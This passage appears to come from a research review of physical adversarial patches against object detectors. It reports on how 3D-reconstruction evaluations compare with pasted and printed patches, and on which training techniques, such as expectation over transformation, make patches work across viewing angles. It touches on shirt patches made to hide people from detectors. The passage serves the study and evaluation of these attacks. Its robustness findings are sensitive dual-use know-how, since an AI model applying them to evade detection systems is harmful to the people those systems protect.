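Yuan and Zhang then compared the printed results with the usual shortcut of distorting a flat patch to fit the view and pasting it into the image. At steep angles and less than a metre away, the pasted patches had a success rate of 60%, while the printed ones had a rate of almost zero. The INRIA scores may also be a poor guide to how printed patches perform, since they come from pasting patches that face the camera.

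The 3D reconstruction matched the printed patches' results much more closely than pasting did, though its best-known figure overstates its accuracy. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement for the reconstruction and 93.5% for pasting, but these figures compare overall success rates, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond three metres and nearly face on, for example, the reconstruction predicted a success rate of 42% when the real rate was 25%. Averaged over the eight combinations of distance and angle, agreement is about 94% for the reconstruction and 81% for pasting, a wider gap than in the overall figures.

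They then rendered 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. Attacks usually worked best near the view the patch was optimised for and weakened as the camera moved away. Larger patches were stronger but failed at the same distances and angles. Of the training techniques they tried, only expectation over transformation made a patch work from many more positions. Almost all of its benefit across viewing angles came from geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Training with only blur, noise and image compression left success close to zero from most positions. For similar reasons, Ji and colleagues trained their learned word on simulated side views, which raised its success on a real road.

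The printability term made little difference in these renderings, whatever its weight, which shows that asking for printable colours weakens an attack only slightly. But the patches in this experiment were never printed, and Yuan and Zhang list print artefacts among the things their evaluation leaves out. The experiment therefore can't show whether the term helps printed patches.

*AdvScene* doesn't test any patches made with diffusion models or GANs. Yuan and Zhang optimised their own patches pixel by pixel, each for one view of one object. When they moved patches to other scenes with the same kind of object, success fell almost to the level without a patch. Shirt patches probably depend less on the scene, because patches for hiding people are trained on hundreds of photographs of different people. That training may also be why DM-NAP worked on film without any simulated turning.

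The same method could compare a GAN patch with a diffusion patch from exactly the same viewpoints if both were on a flat board. It doesn't handle surfaces that bend, so a comparison on shirts would still need people to wear them.
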